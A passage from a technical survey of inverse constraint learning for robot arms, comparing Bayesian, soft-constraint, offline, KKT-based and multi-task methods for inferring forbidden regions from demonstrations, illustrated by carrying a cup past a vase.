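McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, rebuilt the likelihood on this basis. They also had to redefine a violation, because when outcomes are random, almost any action has some chance of leading into a forbidden state. They forbid an action if that chance is above a tolerance, which they infer together with the constraint. Experts who regularly take the close route past the vase evidently tolerate a 3% risk. If they all take the longer way around, their tolerance is probably lower.

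### Keeping several explanations open

The methods so far return a single constraint, even when the demonstrations fit several almost equally well. A Bayesian method returns a probability for each. Suppose there are only two recordings, both of the left detour. Four constraints leave that route open. If all four are equally likely beforehand, the result is:

| Forbidden routes | Probability of one left detour | Probability of two | Probability of this constraint afterwards |
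|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.107 | 0.011 | 0.9% |
| Right only | 0.119 | 0.014 | 1.1% |
| Straight only | 0.5 | 0.25 | 19.6% |
| Straight and right | 1 | 1 | 78.4% |

The straight route has a 98% probability of being forbidden, and the right route about 80%. A planner could treat the straight route as forbidden and request another demonstration before ruling out the right one. One recording of a detour to the right would reduce the 80% to zero.

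Eight more trips to the left would instead raise the probability to 99.9%. This increase would be justified if the operators chose a side at random each time, as the model assumes. If they go left because the controller is easier to turn that way, the probability rises even though the trips aren't evidence of a constraint. Starting with a lower probability for larger constraints helps, but someone has to decide how much lower.

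With more than a few states, there are too many possible constraints to list. Liu and colleagues describe a method that samples candidate constraints and computes the likelihood of the demonstrations under each. This method works mainly in discrete spaces. For continuous spaces, they describe a network that outputs a probability distribution over how permissible each action is, from 0 to 1. A wide distribution means the demonstrations provide little evidence about that action.

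*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses such distributions to let the user choose a confidence level. At 95%, the method scores a trip by the 5th percentile of its distribution instead of the average. If nothing is known about a trip and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average is 0.5 but the 5th percentile is 0.05, so the method treats the trip as nearly forbidden until it has more demonstrations. The method aims for a constraint at least as strict as the true one, and it can indicate when enough demonstrations have been collected.

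These methods take a lot of computing because each candidate constraint requires a new policy. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, also have a person sort the demonstrations into groups from better to worse, then infer the constraints from this ranking without computing any new policies. Their method can also distinguish minor violations from severe ones, which would help if operators had nudged a box in some recordings and broken a vase in others.

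### Experts who sometimes hit the vase

In the original model, a single bad recording can prevent a real constraint from being inferred. If one operator in a thousand takes the straight route and hits the vase, any constraint that forbids the route gives that recording zero probability, which makes the likelihood of the whole dataset zero. Teleoperated data are likely to contain such recordings, since a label like DROID's success mark records only whether the task was completed.

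Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, infer a soft constraint instead, which limits only the average cost. Their procedure keeps a growing set Π of policies and alternates between two problems. It first finds the policy with the highest reward whose expected cost is within the bound ε under the current cost function *c*, and adds that policy to the set. It then looks for a new cost function:

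$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;J_c(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_E)\le\epsilon .$$

*J*<sub>c</sub>(π) is the expected total cost of policy π, and π<sub>E</sub> is the expert's policy. The new cost function maximizes the lowest expected total cost of any policy in the set, while keeping the expert's within the bound.

Suppose one operator in ten takes the straight route, costs range from 0 to 1, and the bound ε on expected cost is 0.1. The first policy always goes straight. Assigning a cost of 1 to the straight route and 0 to the detours gives that policy an expected cost of 1, well above the bound, while the operators' expected cost is 0.1, which still satisfies it. The next policy maximizes reward within the bound, so it goes straight on one trip in ten. The soft constraint therefore allows the policy to hit the vase as often as the operators did, even if they hit it by accident.

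Gaurav and colleagues prove that the alternation ends with a policy equivalent to the expert's if only one policy earns the expert's reward. The cup example doesn't meet this condition, because operators could switch between left and right without changing the reward. The practical version also lacks the guarantee, because it replaces the search for the lowest-cost policy with a weighted mixture of all policies found so far, which is easier to compute. It gives less weight to policies and trips that resemble the expert's, to keep the terms for the expert and the policies from working against each other.

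The mean squared error between the true and recovered constraints ranged from 0.02 to 0.08 in two small grid worlds and two versions of a pole-balancing task, with costs running from 0 to 1. Tests on slippery grids suggest that a little randomness in the demonstrations improves constraint recovery, but too much worsens it. The method learns only one constraint at a time, and it should be slower than earlier methods because it trains policies repeatedly.

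*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) handles occasional violations differently, by extending the maximum-entropy likelihood. According to Gaurav and colleagues, the learned cost enters as a negative reward, so it makes violations less likely but, unlike a hard constraint, does not rule them out.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Each of the alternating methods has to run its policies thousands of times, and early policies produce paths straight through the vase. This is harmless in a simulator, but without one, the robot would have to run those policies on a real table.

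*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) infers constraints from a fixed dataset. Its method, ICSDICE, belongs to a family that works with the distribution of visited states and actions instead of simulating a policy step by step. *DexDICE* (2026) explains that this is possible because a distribution corresponds to a real policy if it satisfies a flow condition, meaning the robot enters each state as often as the dynamics and its earlier actions imply. Finding the best distribution under this condition is a linear program, and the equivalent dual problem is easier to solve from recorded data. The solution is a set of weights on the recorded steps.

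ICSDICE searches for superior distributions, which earn more reward than the expert does. Behavior that appears in such a distribution but that the expert avoids is likely to be constrained. Suppose a dataset has 100 trips, 20 straight and 40 along each of two detours, and the experts' trips are all detours. If we simplify by weighting whole trips, a weight of 5 for each straight trip and 0 for each detour gives a distribution of only straight trips, which earns -4. The experts earn -6 and never go straight, so the cost belongs on the straight route. Quan and colleagues also push the learned costs to be sparse, so that the method assigns a cost to an action only when there is a reason to.

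According to *DexDICE*, the method needs rewards but no cost labels. It still needs the 20 straight trips. If nobody had driven through the vase, the method would have no such trips to weight more heavily, and the dataset would contain no sign that the shortcut exists. Zhang and colleagues object to this dependence on unsafe recordings. A dataset collected only by careful operators would need additional data, perhaps from an earlier robot that did not avoid the vase.

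### How a wrong reward creates a false constraint

Nearly all of these methods take the reward as given. When it is wrong, they explain the difference with a constraint.

Suppose there is no vase and the straight route is perfectly safe, but it requires an awkward twist of the wrist that operators dislike as much as 5 extra steps. To them, the straight route is worth -9 and each detour -6. They go straight on only 2.4% of trips, and there is a 78% chance that none of ten recordings shows it. An engineer who assumes a reward of -1 per step gets ten detours and does the same calculation as before:

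| Reward used in the calculation | Straight route | Detours | Odds in favor of a constraint after ten detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed, steps only | -4 | -6 | 5 million to one |
| The operators' actual reward | -9 | -6 | 1.3 to one |

Both rows use the same recordings. With the right reward, they are almost no evidence of a forbidden region, because an unrestricted operator would have avoided the straight route anyway. With the wrong reward, they seem to be overwhelming evidence, and ten more detours would raise the odds to 27 trillion to one. More data can expose the mistake only if someone eventually takes the straight route.

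An expert who is worse at the task than the model assumes has a similar effect. Gaurav and colleagues expect their method to respond to poor demonstrations by finding a different constraint under which those demonstrations are optimal. A wrong reward can also hide a real constraint. If the engineer's reward already favored the detours over the straight route, the method could explain them without a constraint and would find no limit at the vase.

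Scobee and Sastry's experiment with the volunteers suggests a way to check the reward. They first recorded people crossing the empty floor and learned the reward from those trips, rather than assuming that people want the shortest path. Only changes in behavior after the obstacle appeared then counted as evidence of a constraint. For the cup, an engineer could record the operators with and without the vase. If they take 6 steps without it too, the detour is a habit. This takes extra recording time and works only for hazards that someone can remove, which excludes the edge of the table and the robot's own body.

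The simulator has to allow the shortcut, but it doesn't need to include the reason for avoiding it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with two bridges, the shorter of which has a lion on it. The lion is missing from the simulator, but the policy still learns to avoid that bridge because the expert took the longer one. An arm can likewise learn to avoid a vase that its simulator doesn't contain. If the simulator has an immovable block there instead, no policy can take the straight route, so comparing the policy with the operators can't establish whether they were protecting the vase.

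## How do the conditions for an optimal path reveal a constraint?

If moving a path slightly closer to the vase would improve it and a skilled operator does not do so, a constraint probably forbids the move at that point. Constrained inverse optimal control expresses this reasoning in equations. It can locate a point on a constraint's boundary from a single good demonstration, whereas the maximum-entropy methods consider how often experts avoid a whole route. But the demonstration has to be close to optimal, and the method needs a known or learned model of how the robot moves.

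### Twenty centimeters from the straight line

In this branch the demonstrator minimizes a task cost *f*, such as path length. This cost is the negative of the reward, not the measure of harm from the cup example. It must be smooth because the equations use its gradient. A reward of -1 per step stays the same when the path shifts by a millimeter, so its gradient is zero.

Write the constraint as *g*(*x*) ≤ 0. If *x* has the lowest cost among the permitted choices near it, then apart from some degenerate cases there is a number λ, called a multiplier, that satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions:

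| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | ∇*f*(*x*) + λ∇*g*(*x*) = 0 | The constraint exactly balances the pull toward lower cost |
| Feasibility | *g*(*x*) ≤ 0 | The demonstrator obeys the constraint |
| Nonnegative multiplier | λ ≥ 0 | A constraint can only push away from the forbidden side |
| Complementary slackness | λ*g*(*x*) = 0 | A constraint pushes only where the path touches its boundary |

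The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which in one dimension is the slope.

Let *x* be the arm's sideways distance from the straight line in meters, and suppose the demonstrator minimizes *x*² yet keeps *x* = 0.2. The slope of the cost there is 2*x* = 0.4. Without a constraint, stationarity would require a slope of 0, so λ must be positive. By complementary slackness, 0.2 m is then on a constraint boundary. The cost falls toward the straight line, so the forbidden side is the one nearer the line. If the rule is "stay at least 0.2 m away", then *g*(*x*) = 0.2 - *x* has a slope of -1, and stationarity gives λ = 0.4.

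At *x* = 0, the slope is 0 and λ = 0 satisfies every condition, so the path reveals no active constraint. The table may be empty, or the vase may be somewhere the path did not go near.

Even at 0.2 m, the conditions give only the boundary and its direction. They do not show how far the forbidden region extends behind it, so a thin pole and a wide vase would look the same. The size of λ does not describe the region either, because writing the same rule as 2(0.2 - *x*) ≤ 0 doubles the slope of *g* and halves λ to 0.2.

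On a whole path, the conditions also show when the constraint was active. Take five successive sideways positions of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 m, with the start and goal fixed, and let the cost be the sum of the squared distances between neighboring positions. The slope at position *t* is

$$2\,(2x_t-x_{t-1}-x_{t+1}).$$

The multiplier is 0 at both points where the position is 0.1 m, and it is 0.4 at the peak, so the path touches the boundary only at the peak. The methods that forbid whole routes could not distinguish a forbidden position at the vase from a forbidden position one step earlier.

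A real arm's dynamics link each state to the next, and the arm has known limits, such as how far a joint can turn. These known constraints have their own multipliers in the conditions and may explain a slope that looks like evidence of a vase. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, use a test from earlier work to check whether they do. It sets the unknown constraint's multiplier to zero at one moment and searches for values of the other multipliers that still balance the equation. If there are none, the unknown constraint must have been active at that moment. The test may miss some moments when the constraint is active, but on a locally optimal path it never marks the constraint as active when it isn't.

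The KKT conditions require only that a path be locally optimal. Suppose the left detour takes 6 steps and the right one 7, and an operator goes right without noticing that left is shorter. The conditions then imply only that an obstacle lies immediately beside the right-hand path, whereas someone who assumes that experts always find the best route would conclude that the left detour is forbidden.

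### Sampling the shortcuts

The 2018 method of Chou and colleagues uses optimality without gradients. It samples trajectories with a lower cost than the demonstration, which must be unsafe because the demonstration is optimal. The sampling technique, hit-and-run, starts from a known trajectory and repeatedly changes it by a random amount in a random direction, keeping the cost below the demonstration's.

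A lower-cost trajectory tells us less about the constraint when it contains many positions that the demonstration doesn't. The straight route past the vase has three positions between start and goal, and at least one must be forbidden. This rules out only one of the eight ways to label the three positions as safe or forbidden. If the sampled trajectory differs from the demonstration in only one position, that position must be forbidden, which halves the number of possible constraints. Chou and colleagues therefore vary short stretches of a demonstration and hold the rest fixed.

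In one example, a grid of 25 cells allows about 33.6 million possible sets of forbidden cells. Four safe demonstrations reduce these to 256, and taking into account the shorter routes that the expert passed over leaves three. No further task can distinguish between these three, because no shorter route crosses just one of the two cells still in doubt.

Chou and colleagues prove that if the robot moves at most 2 cm per step, this evidence can identify forbidden states only within 2 cm of an obstacle's surface. The limit is less serious than it sounds, because a robot that starts outside must land in that outer layer before it can go deeper. A bigger problem is that the evidence often covers only part of the layer. Along a long straight side, for instance, there may be no shorter path that enters the obstacle at just one state.

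The grid becomes impractical in higher dimensions. Chou, Ozay and Berenson, in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, replaced it in 2019 with a shape described by a few numbers θ, such as the edges of a box. The forbidden region *A*(θ) has to satisfy two requirements:

- every state in a demonstration lies outside *A*(θ)
- at least one state in each cheaper trajectory lies inside *A*(θ)

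For boxes and other shapes with flat sides, this is a mixed-integer program. The edge positions can take any value, and a yes-or-no variable for each state on a lower-cost trajectory marks whether that state must be inside the shape. A solver looks for values that meet every requirement.

Suppose the forbidden region is a single interval of sideways positions. One operator passes 10 cm to the left of center and another 10 cm to the right, each as close as allowed. Sampling produces passes at -9, -5, 0, 5 and 9 cm that score better on the task objective. Any interval that fits must contain -9 and 9 but neither -10 nor 10. Everything from -9 to 9 cm is guaranteed forbidden, including 3 cm, which no sample crossed. Everything beyond 10 cm on either side is guaranteed safe, including 30 cm, where nobody went. The gaps between 9 and 10 cm on each side remain undecided. If both operators had gone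 left, the right detour would also be undecided, whereas a maximum-likelihood method would tend to classify it as forbidden.

To classify a state, Chou and colleagues add the requirement that it is safe and run the solver again. If no θ satisfies all the requirements, the state is guaranteed forbidden. If they instead require the state to be forbidden and no θ works, it is guaranteed safe. They prove that these labels are correct when the assumed family of shapes includes the true one. If two intervals are possible instead of one, 3 cm could lie in a gap between them, and 30 cm could lie in the second one. The guarantees remain valid but cover less if the family allows too many simple shapes, and they are lost if it allows too few. The number needed cannot be determined from the demonstrations alone.

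The most demanding test used a simulated seven-joint arm, which might be bringing someone a cup. The method had to recover twelve unknown numbers that set the upper and lower limits on the position and orientation of the arm's hand. From seven computed demonstrations, every label it guaranteed was correct, and the recovered limits matched the true ones almost exactly. Two demonstrations were enough to recover limits on a simulated quadrotor's rotation speeds. Two were also enough to recover a forbidden rectangle in a task where a simulated arm pushes a block, even though information about how the block moves came only from a simulator. A neural network trained on the same safe and unsafe trajectories was less accurate in all three tests.

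The researchers chose demonstrations that were informative about the constraint, so the small numbers of demonstrations come from favorable cases. The integer program also grows with each added trajectory, which would make it hard to use on a dataset as large as DROID.

### Asking for a more informative trip

Carrying the cup across an empty part of the table adds nothing about the vase. Qiu and colleagues therefore choose the start and goal of each new demonstration. Their method works in rounds:

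1. Use the KKT conditions to find where existing demonstrations touch the constraint and which way its boundary faces.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point.
3. Draw several plausible constraints from this model and find the most uncertain point on the boundary of each.
4. Choose starts and goals for which the best path should press against the boundary near these points.
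5. Add the new demonstrations and repeat.

For the vase, this would mean placing the start and goal on opposite sides of a part of its outline that is still unclear, so that the shortest path has to bend around that part.

Qiu and colleagues compared this method with choosing starts and goals at random. For three obstacles around a simulated wheeled robot, their method misclassified at most 0.4% of 2,500 test points, while random choice misclassified between 0.9% and 5.1%. For a simulated quadcopter, the error rates were 0.8% with their method and 5.8% with random choice. The random method's errors clustered near the boundary, where a robot taking the shortest detour would travel. They also tested a real seven-joint arm with a physical obstacle and report that their method recovered the constraint better, but they give no error rate because sampling a seven-dimensional space is difficult.

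The method obtains its new demonstrations by solving an optimization problem with the true constraint, so this doesn't show how well a person would respond to the requests. Some requests might also be impossible to fulfill, because a start or goal only needs a 55% probability of being safe under the model, or 30% in one of the searches. A proposed start could therefore be inside the vase.

### Learned dynamics and imagined shortcuts

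The KKT conditions include the gradient of the robot's dynamics, but exact equations for these dynamics are often unavailable when a complicated robot is in contact with objects. Counterfactual KKT, a method from Zhang and colleagues in October 2026, is meant to work without these equations. It also drops the assumption that the constraint has a known shape. It represents the constraint with a neural network ĉ, which should be positive for forbidden states and actions and at most zero for permitted ones.

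The method first trains a second network *F̂* on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action. It then trains ĉ with a loss based on the KKT conditions, averaged over the expert's recorded steps:

$$L_{\text{KKT}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\nabla(-r+\tilde\lambda\hat c+\tilde\nu^{\top}\hat F)\big\|^{2}+10\max(\hat c,0)^{2}+0.01\,(\tilde\lambda\hat c)^{2}+0.1\,|\hat c|\Big]$$

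The first term measures how far a step is from stationarity. The second penalizes classifying an expert's step as forbidden, and the third penalizes a positive multiplier away from the boundary. The last keeps the network from placing every demonstration deep inside the permitted region. The multiplier λ̃ is calculated directly from ĉ so that it stays positive, and ν̃ is the multiplier for the dynamics.

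This approximates the KKT conditions because it treats each step separately, whereas the exact conditions link neighboring steps. Zhang and colleagues also tried the linked version, but the loss became infinite or undefined on two of the simulated robots, and the reward collapsed on the others.

The expert's steps are all permitted, so this loss contains little information about states the expert avoided. The method therefore imagines alternatives:

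1. Take a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration.
2. Add random noise to the actions to create 64 variations, and use *F̂* to predict where each would lead.
3. Add up the predicted reward of each variation, plus an estimate of the reward still obtainable from its final state.
4. Keep the variations that score higher than the expert's own actions, replayed in the same model from the same start.
5. Train ĉ to be clearly positive on average along the variations that remain.

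Step 3 includes the estimate because a variation could do well for 24 steps and end in a bad position. Zhang and colleagues prove that a variation with a higher score must break the constraint somewhere, provided the expert is globally optimal and both the predictions and the estimates are exact. These conditions don't hold exactly in practice, so they checked the variations against the true constraint. In five simulated tasks, between 92% and 100% of the selected variations contained at least one forbidden state.

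That check used the states that *F̂* predicted, so it does not establish that the robot would have reached them. This is a concern because the noise is large, with a standard deviation of 2 in these tasks, while actions only range from -1 to 1. Roughly six in ten perturbed actions are therefore cut off at a limit. *F̂* learned only from the expert's steps but has to predict the effects of much more extreme actions. Zhang and colleagues list this dependence on the learned dynamics as a limitation.

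### Results against ICSDICE

Zhang and colleagues mainly compared Counterfactual KKT with ICSDICE, which infers constraints by reweighting recorded trips to find behavior that outscores the expert. In four two-dimensional mazes, they measured the overlap between the true and inferred forbidden regions, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap averaged 0.71 for Counterfactual KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE. When they planned routes with the inferred maps, the share of time spent in forbidden areas ranged from 4% to 9% with Counterfactual KKT and from 14% to 21% with ICSDICE. Even a planner with the true map entered forbidden areas at some corners, so part of the time Counterfactual KKT's routes spent there comes from inaccurate steering.

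The larger tests used simulated walking robots, each with a hidden limit. The last two columns show the average number of violating steps in an episode of 1,000:

| Robot | Hidden limit | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Speed of four joints | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Angle of the foot joint | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah | Position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
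| Walker | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

Two of these limits are on forward speed, which directly raises the reward, so almost any motion that scores higher breaks them. The HalfCheetah task is most like keeping an arm away from a vase, because it limits where the robot may be. It also shows the smallest improvement, and results vary so much across the ten training runs that this improvement could be due to chance.

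Counterfactual KKT inferred its constraints from 50,000 expert steps, while ICSDICE also used 200,000 steps of worse behavior that could include violations. In both cases, however, the policies in the table learned from those extra steps, with the inferred constraint used to filter out any classified as unsafe. The experiments therefore show that a constraint can be inferred without unsafe data, but not that these policies can be trained without it.

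Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. With only the imagined alternatives, ĉ ranked forbidden states above permitted ones fairly well but classified every recorded step outside the demonstrations as forbidden. With only the KKT loss, it usually permitted too much, and in four of the five tasks its ranking was close to chance or worse. This agrees with the one-dimensional example, where the conditions fix a point on the boundary but give little information about other points. In the full method, the KKT loss mainly helps place the dividing line correctly.

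In a separate experiment, the constraint again had a known form with one unknown number, which Zhang and colleagues estimated from a single demonstration by combining learned dynamics with a mixed-integer program. For HalfCheetah, the true limit was a position of -3. Their estimate was -2.98, while a version of ICSDICE with the same form gave -1.23. For the ant, where the true limit was also -3, both methods were off by nearly one unit. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of -2.05 forbids some safe positions, while the ICSDICE estimate of -3.99 permits some forbidden ones.

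### What each method requires

| Method | Robot's dynamics | Form of the constraint | Data in the experiments described here | Exposure to violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling cheaper trajectories | Equations or a simulator | Boxes or other simple shapes | 2 to 7 demonstrations per robot task | Only in calculated samples |
| Active constraint learning | Known equations | Flexible but smooth | A few rounds of chosen demonstrations | None in the demonstrations |
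| Alternating ICRL | A simulator or the real robot | Neural network | Demonstrations and repeated policy runs | Early policies break the constraint |
| ICSDICE | Recorded steps | Neural network | 50,000 expert and 200,000 other steps | In the recordings |
| Counterfactual KKT | Learned from demonstrations | Neural network | 50,000 expert steps | Only in a learned model |

The few demonstrations in the first row suffice because a person supplied the constraint's shape. When the shape is unknown, Counterfactual KKT needs about as many expert steps as ICSDICE. Zhang and colleagues also compared its KKT loss, without the imagined alternatives, with three ICRL methods that explore as they learn. On one version of HalfCheetah, the KKT loss led to fewer violations than two of these methods and did about as well as the third, although it used only the demonstrations.

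The KKT methods need the slope of the reward as well as its values. A learned reward can have accurate values but a very inaccurate slope. Suppose the estimate of *x*² is off by 0.001 sin(1000*x*). The error in the value is at most 0.001, but the error in the slope can reach 1, more than twice the 0.4 that revealed the boundary. Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a learned one in five tasks. Training it to match the true slopes as well as the values lowered violations in all five, for example from 133.5 to 51.1 for HalfCheetah. This training requires the true slopes, so it would not help someone who does not know the true reward.

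### Paths that are not locally optimal

People rarely take the best possible path. If the vase requires a distance of 0.2 m and a cautious operator keeps 0.25 m, the slope is 0.5 and the conditions place the boundary at 0.25 m, which is 5 cm too conservative. If there is no vase and the operator drifts 5 cm to the side, the slope of 0.1 looks like evidence of a constraint that does not exist.

Small tremors are a serious problem because real recordings contain many closely spaced readings. Suppose a trip of 300 steps moves steadily out to 0.2 m and back. With the cost used earlier for five positions, the slope at the peak is only about 0.0053, because the position changes so little at each step. A 1 mm tremor in a single reading produces a slope of 0.004. Smoothing the recording would reduce the tremor but would also round off the corner at the vase.

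Methods that sample lower-cost trajectories can require a margin instead. In their 2018 study, Chou and colleagues recorded people steering a simulated car around an obstacle. They treated any trajectory with less than 90% of the human's cost as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability of being unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0, so a trajectory with 95% of the human's cost had a probability of 0.5. The inferred map had the largest error of any in their experiments.

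The 2019 study used the same 90% threshold for five demonstrations in which a person moved the seven-joint arm in virtual reality. Because some requirements could still conflict, the solver could drop a few of the supposedly unsafe trajectories but kept as many as possible. The recovered limits were close to the true ones but slightly too strict in places. With fewer than five demonstrations, one limit on the hand's orientation was much too strict.

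Even computed demonstrations can be imperfect. Zhang and colleagues link the large error for the ant to demonstrations that satisfied the KKT conditions less closely. Neither they nor Qiu and colleagues tested their methods on human demonstrations.

Recordings from an empty table can expose a wrong reward. They would also help here, because slopes would then count as evidence of a constraint only if they were larger than those found without the vase.

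## What exactly is recovered, and does it transfer?

An inferred constraint usually forbids more than the expert's actual limit does. It may rule out safe routes that no demonstrator took, and states where no collision has happened yet but the demonstrator's robot could no longer avoid one. Demonstrations of varied tasks help show that such routes are safe. The states that make a collision inevitable remain forbidden, and they differ between robots, so a constraint learned on one arm may not suit another.

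### Habits that look like limits

If all ten operators carry the cup past the vase on the left, the maximum-entropy likelihood is 1,024 times higher when the safe detour on the right is forbidden too. The recordings don't show whether the operators went left out of habit, for comfort or because they thought something on the right would break. Kim and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to choose between two constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits.

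Inverse constraint learning can infer a false constraint from the limits of the control equipment, just as it can from a demonstrator's habits. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes competent experts whose control interface forces them into inefficient paths. If a joystick moves the arm along only one axis at a time, no recording contains a diagonal movement. A method given a reward for faster paths will then infer that diagonal movements are forbidden.

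An overly conservative constraint can make a task impossible. If someone later puts a second vase on the left-hand route, a planner that treats the right-hand detour as forbidden has no available route.

Test scores don't always reveal whether a method forbids too much. To compare inferred maze maps with the true ones, Zhang and colleagues marked as forbidden the 15% of positions with the highest inferred cost, and they did this for every method. Their method's average overlap of 0.71 therefore shows that it located the obstacles fairly well, but not whether it would have forbidden too much of the maze with a threshold of its own.

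### One constraint for many tasks

Operators who prefer the left will still go right if the task requires it. If someone asks for a spoon to the right of the vase, a single trip to fetch it rules out any constraint that forbids the positions along the way.

Kim and colleagues use this idea in a game between a constraint and a set of policies, one for each task. Each round has two steps:

1. For each task, train the policy that earns the most reward without breaking the current constraint.
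2. Consider only constraints that every expert obeys, and choose the one that penalizes the policies trained so far the most compared with the experts.

For *K* tasks and the latest policies alone, the second step is

$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c}\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_c(\pi_k)-J_c(\pi_k^{E})\big],$$

where *J*<sub>c</sub>(π) is again the expected total cost of a policy and π<sub>k</sub><sup>E</sup> is the expert's policy for task *k*. The method requires a known reward for each task, and the robot's dynamics and the constraint must be the same in all of them.

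With a single task, this game has the same weakness as earlier methods, since the best move in step 2 can be to forbid every state the expert did not visit. Using several tasks narrows this set to the states that no expert visited in any task.

The main experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze of 100 cells, 36 of them walls. The robot could walk through walls, but the simulator assigned a penalty for doing so, which the learning method never received. Each of the ten tasks had its goal in a different cell of the right-hand column. In the published maps, a constraint learned from one task marks all 36 wall cells as forbidden, but also 15 of the 64 free cells, including seven of the ten goals. The constraint learned jointly from all ten tasks matches the real maze in every cell.

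Combining ten separately learned constraints worked much worse. Averaging them blocked 16 free cells, and taking the strictest value for each cell blocked 33. Kim and colleagues don't report the opposite rule, which would forbid a cell only if all ten constraints forbid it. That rule would be closer to the argument about the spoon, since one safe crossing is enough to show that a cell is allowed.

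The experiment shows that varied tasks can remove false walls, but the experts were computed policies that knew where the walls were, and the researchers tested the result on the same ten tasks. In separate single-task tests, Kim and colleagues restricted the constraint to a linear function of the robot's speed or position. The method recovered a speed limit of 0.75 to within 0.006 and the slope of a boundary almost exactly. Much of this accuracy probably comes from the restriction, because a linear constraint has few ways to forbid safe behavior.

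Kim and colleagues prove that guaranteeing exact recovery takes one task, with an independent expert policy, for every combination of state and action. A table with 100 cells and four directions of movement would need 400 tasks. The proof also assumes that each expert sometimes takes every available action, so it doesn't cover a hard constraint such as never touching the vase. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too strong a goal for realistic problems.

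Their more practical result assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. With enough tasks, a policy trained under the learned constraint will, on average, violate the real constraint only slightly more than the experts do and earn only slightly less reward. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many tasks. Because the guarantee is an average, a rare task that takes the arm behind the vase could still go badly wrong.

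Adding more tasks also can't remove the effect of an interface limit or operator habit that all the tasks share. The joystick prevents diagonal movements whether the operator is carrying a cup or fetching a spoon, and an operator who habitually leaves an extra 10 cm will do so in both tasks. An engineer can handle the interface limit fairly easily by giving the learning policies the same joystick, but a personal safety margin is harder to separate from the real constraint.

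### When nobody knows the rewards

Kim and colleagues' method requires knowing what each expert was trying to achieve. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) drops that requirement. It describes each policy by its feature expectations, the average totals of chosen quantities over a trip, such as the number of collisions or the seconds spent near the vase. It assumes that the true cost is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights *w*, and must stay below an unknown bound *b*.

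If *f*(π<sub>i</sub>) is the list of feature expectations for demonstrator *i*, and every demonstrator is safe, then *w*·*f*(π<sub>i</sub>) ≤ *b* for all of them. Any weighted average of the demonstrators also satisfies the limit:

$$w\cdot\sum_i\alpha_i f(\pi_i)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,\big(w\cdot f(\pi_i)\big)\le b,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1 .$$

The set of all such averages is called the convex hull. A new policy whose feature expectations lie in the hull is safe, whatever the weights and the bound are.

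Suppose two operators never hit the vase, but one spends 2 seconds near it per trip and the other spends 6. The hull contains every policy with no collisions and between 2 and 6 seconds near the vase. A policy that takes a wide detour and spends no time near the vase lies outside the hull, so the method rejects it.

The hull excludes the wide detour because the demonstrations can't rule out a constraint that requires at least 2 seconds near the vase. For any point outside the hull, some limit on a weighted sum allows what all the demonstrators did but forbids that point. The hull is therefore the largest set that can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. An engineer who knows that keeping farther from the vase is never harmful could add that assumption and accept the wide detour.

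Kim and colleagues object that this method merely replays earlier behavior and may do very badly on a new task. How serious this is depends on the features. If there are only a few, many different trips have the same feature averages, so the policy can do something new. If there is one for every position on the table, the policy can do little more than mix the demonstrated trips.

But using too few features can make the guarantee meaningless. If the only feature is the average sideways position, the hull of demonstrations that pass at -20 cm and +20 cm includes 0, where the vase stands. The proof doesn't apply here because a collision isn't a weighted multiple of the sideways position. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) also represents the safe region as a convex set of features, but describes the hull of averages as unsuitable for the environments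 it tests.

Lindner and colleagues tested their method in grid worlds and at a simulated road intersection. They report that the learned constraints transferred safely to new goals (from turning left or right to going straight) and new dynamics (from defensive to aggressive traffic). If no suitable policy lies in the hull, the car falls back on a default controller.

### When it is too late to brake

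Suppose the demonstrations cover every safe state, so that habits no longer matter. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ideal result is then the backward reachable tube. This tube contains the failure set, which is the states in which the cup has already hit the vase, and all the states from which the robot can't avoid hitting it, so it is usually larger than the failure set alone.

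If an arm moves straight toward the vase at speed *v* and can brake at a rate *a*, it needs a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. The tube contains every combination of speed and distance for which the remaining distance is shorter than that:

| Speed toward the vase | Stopping distance when braking at 1 m/s² | Stopping distance when braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 3.1 cm | 0.8 cm |
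| 0.5 m/s | 12.5 cm | 3.1 cm |
| 1 m/s | 50 cm | 12.5 cm |

An operator using the arm with the weaker brakes never lets the cup head straight for the vase at 0.5 m/s from 10 cm away, because a collision would then be unavoidable. The recordings therefore don't contain this state, even though the cup isn't touching anything in it.

Qadri and colleagues state this as a lemma. An expert who maximizes some objective while avoiding the failure set has exactly the same best policies as one who avoids the whole tube. The proof has two steps:

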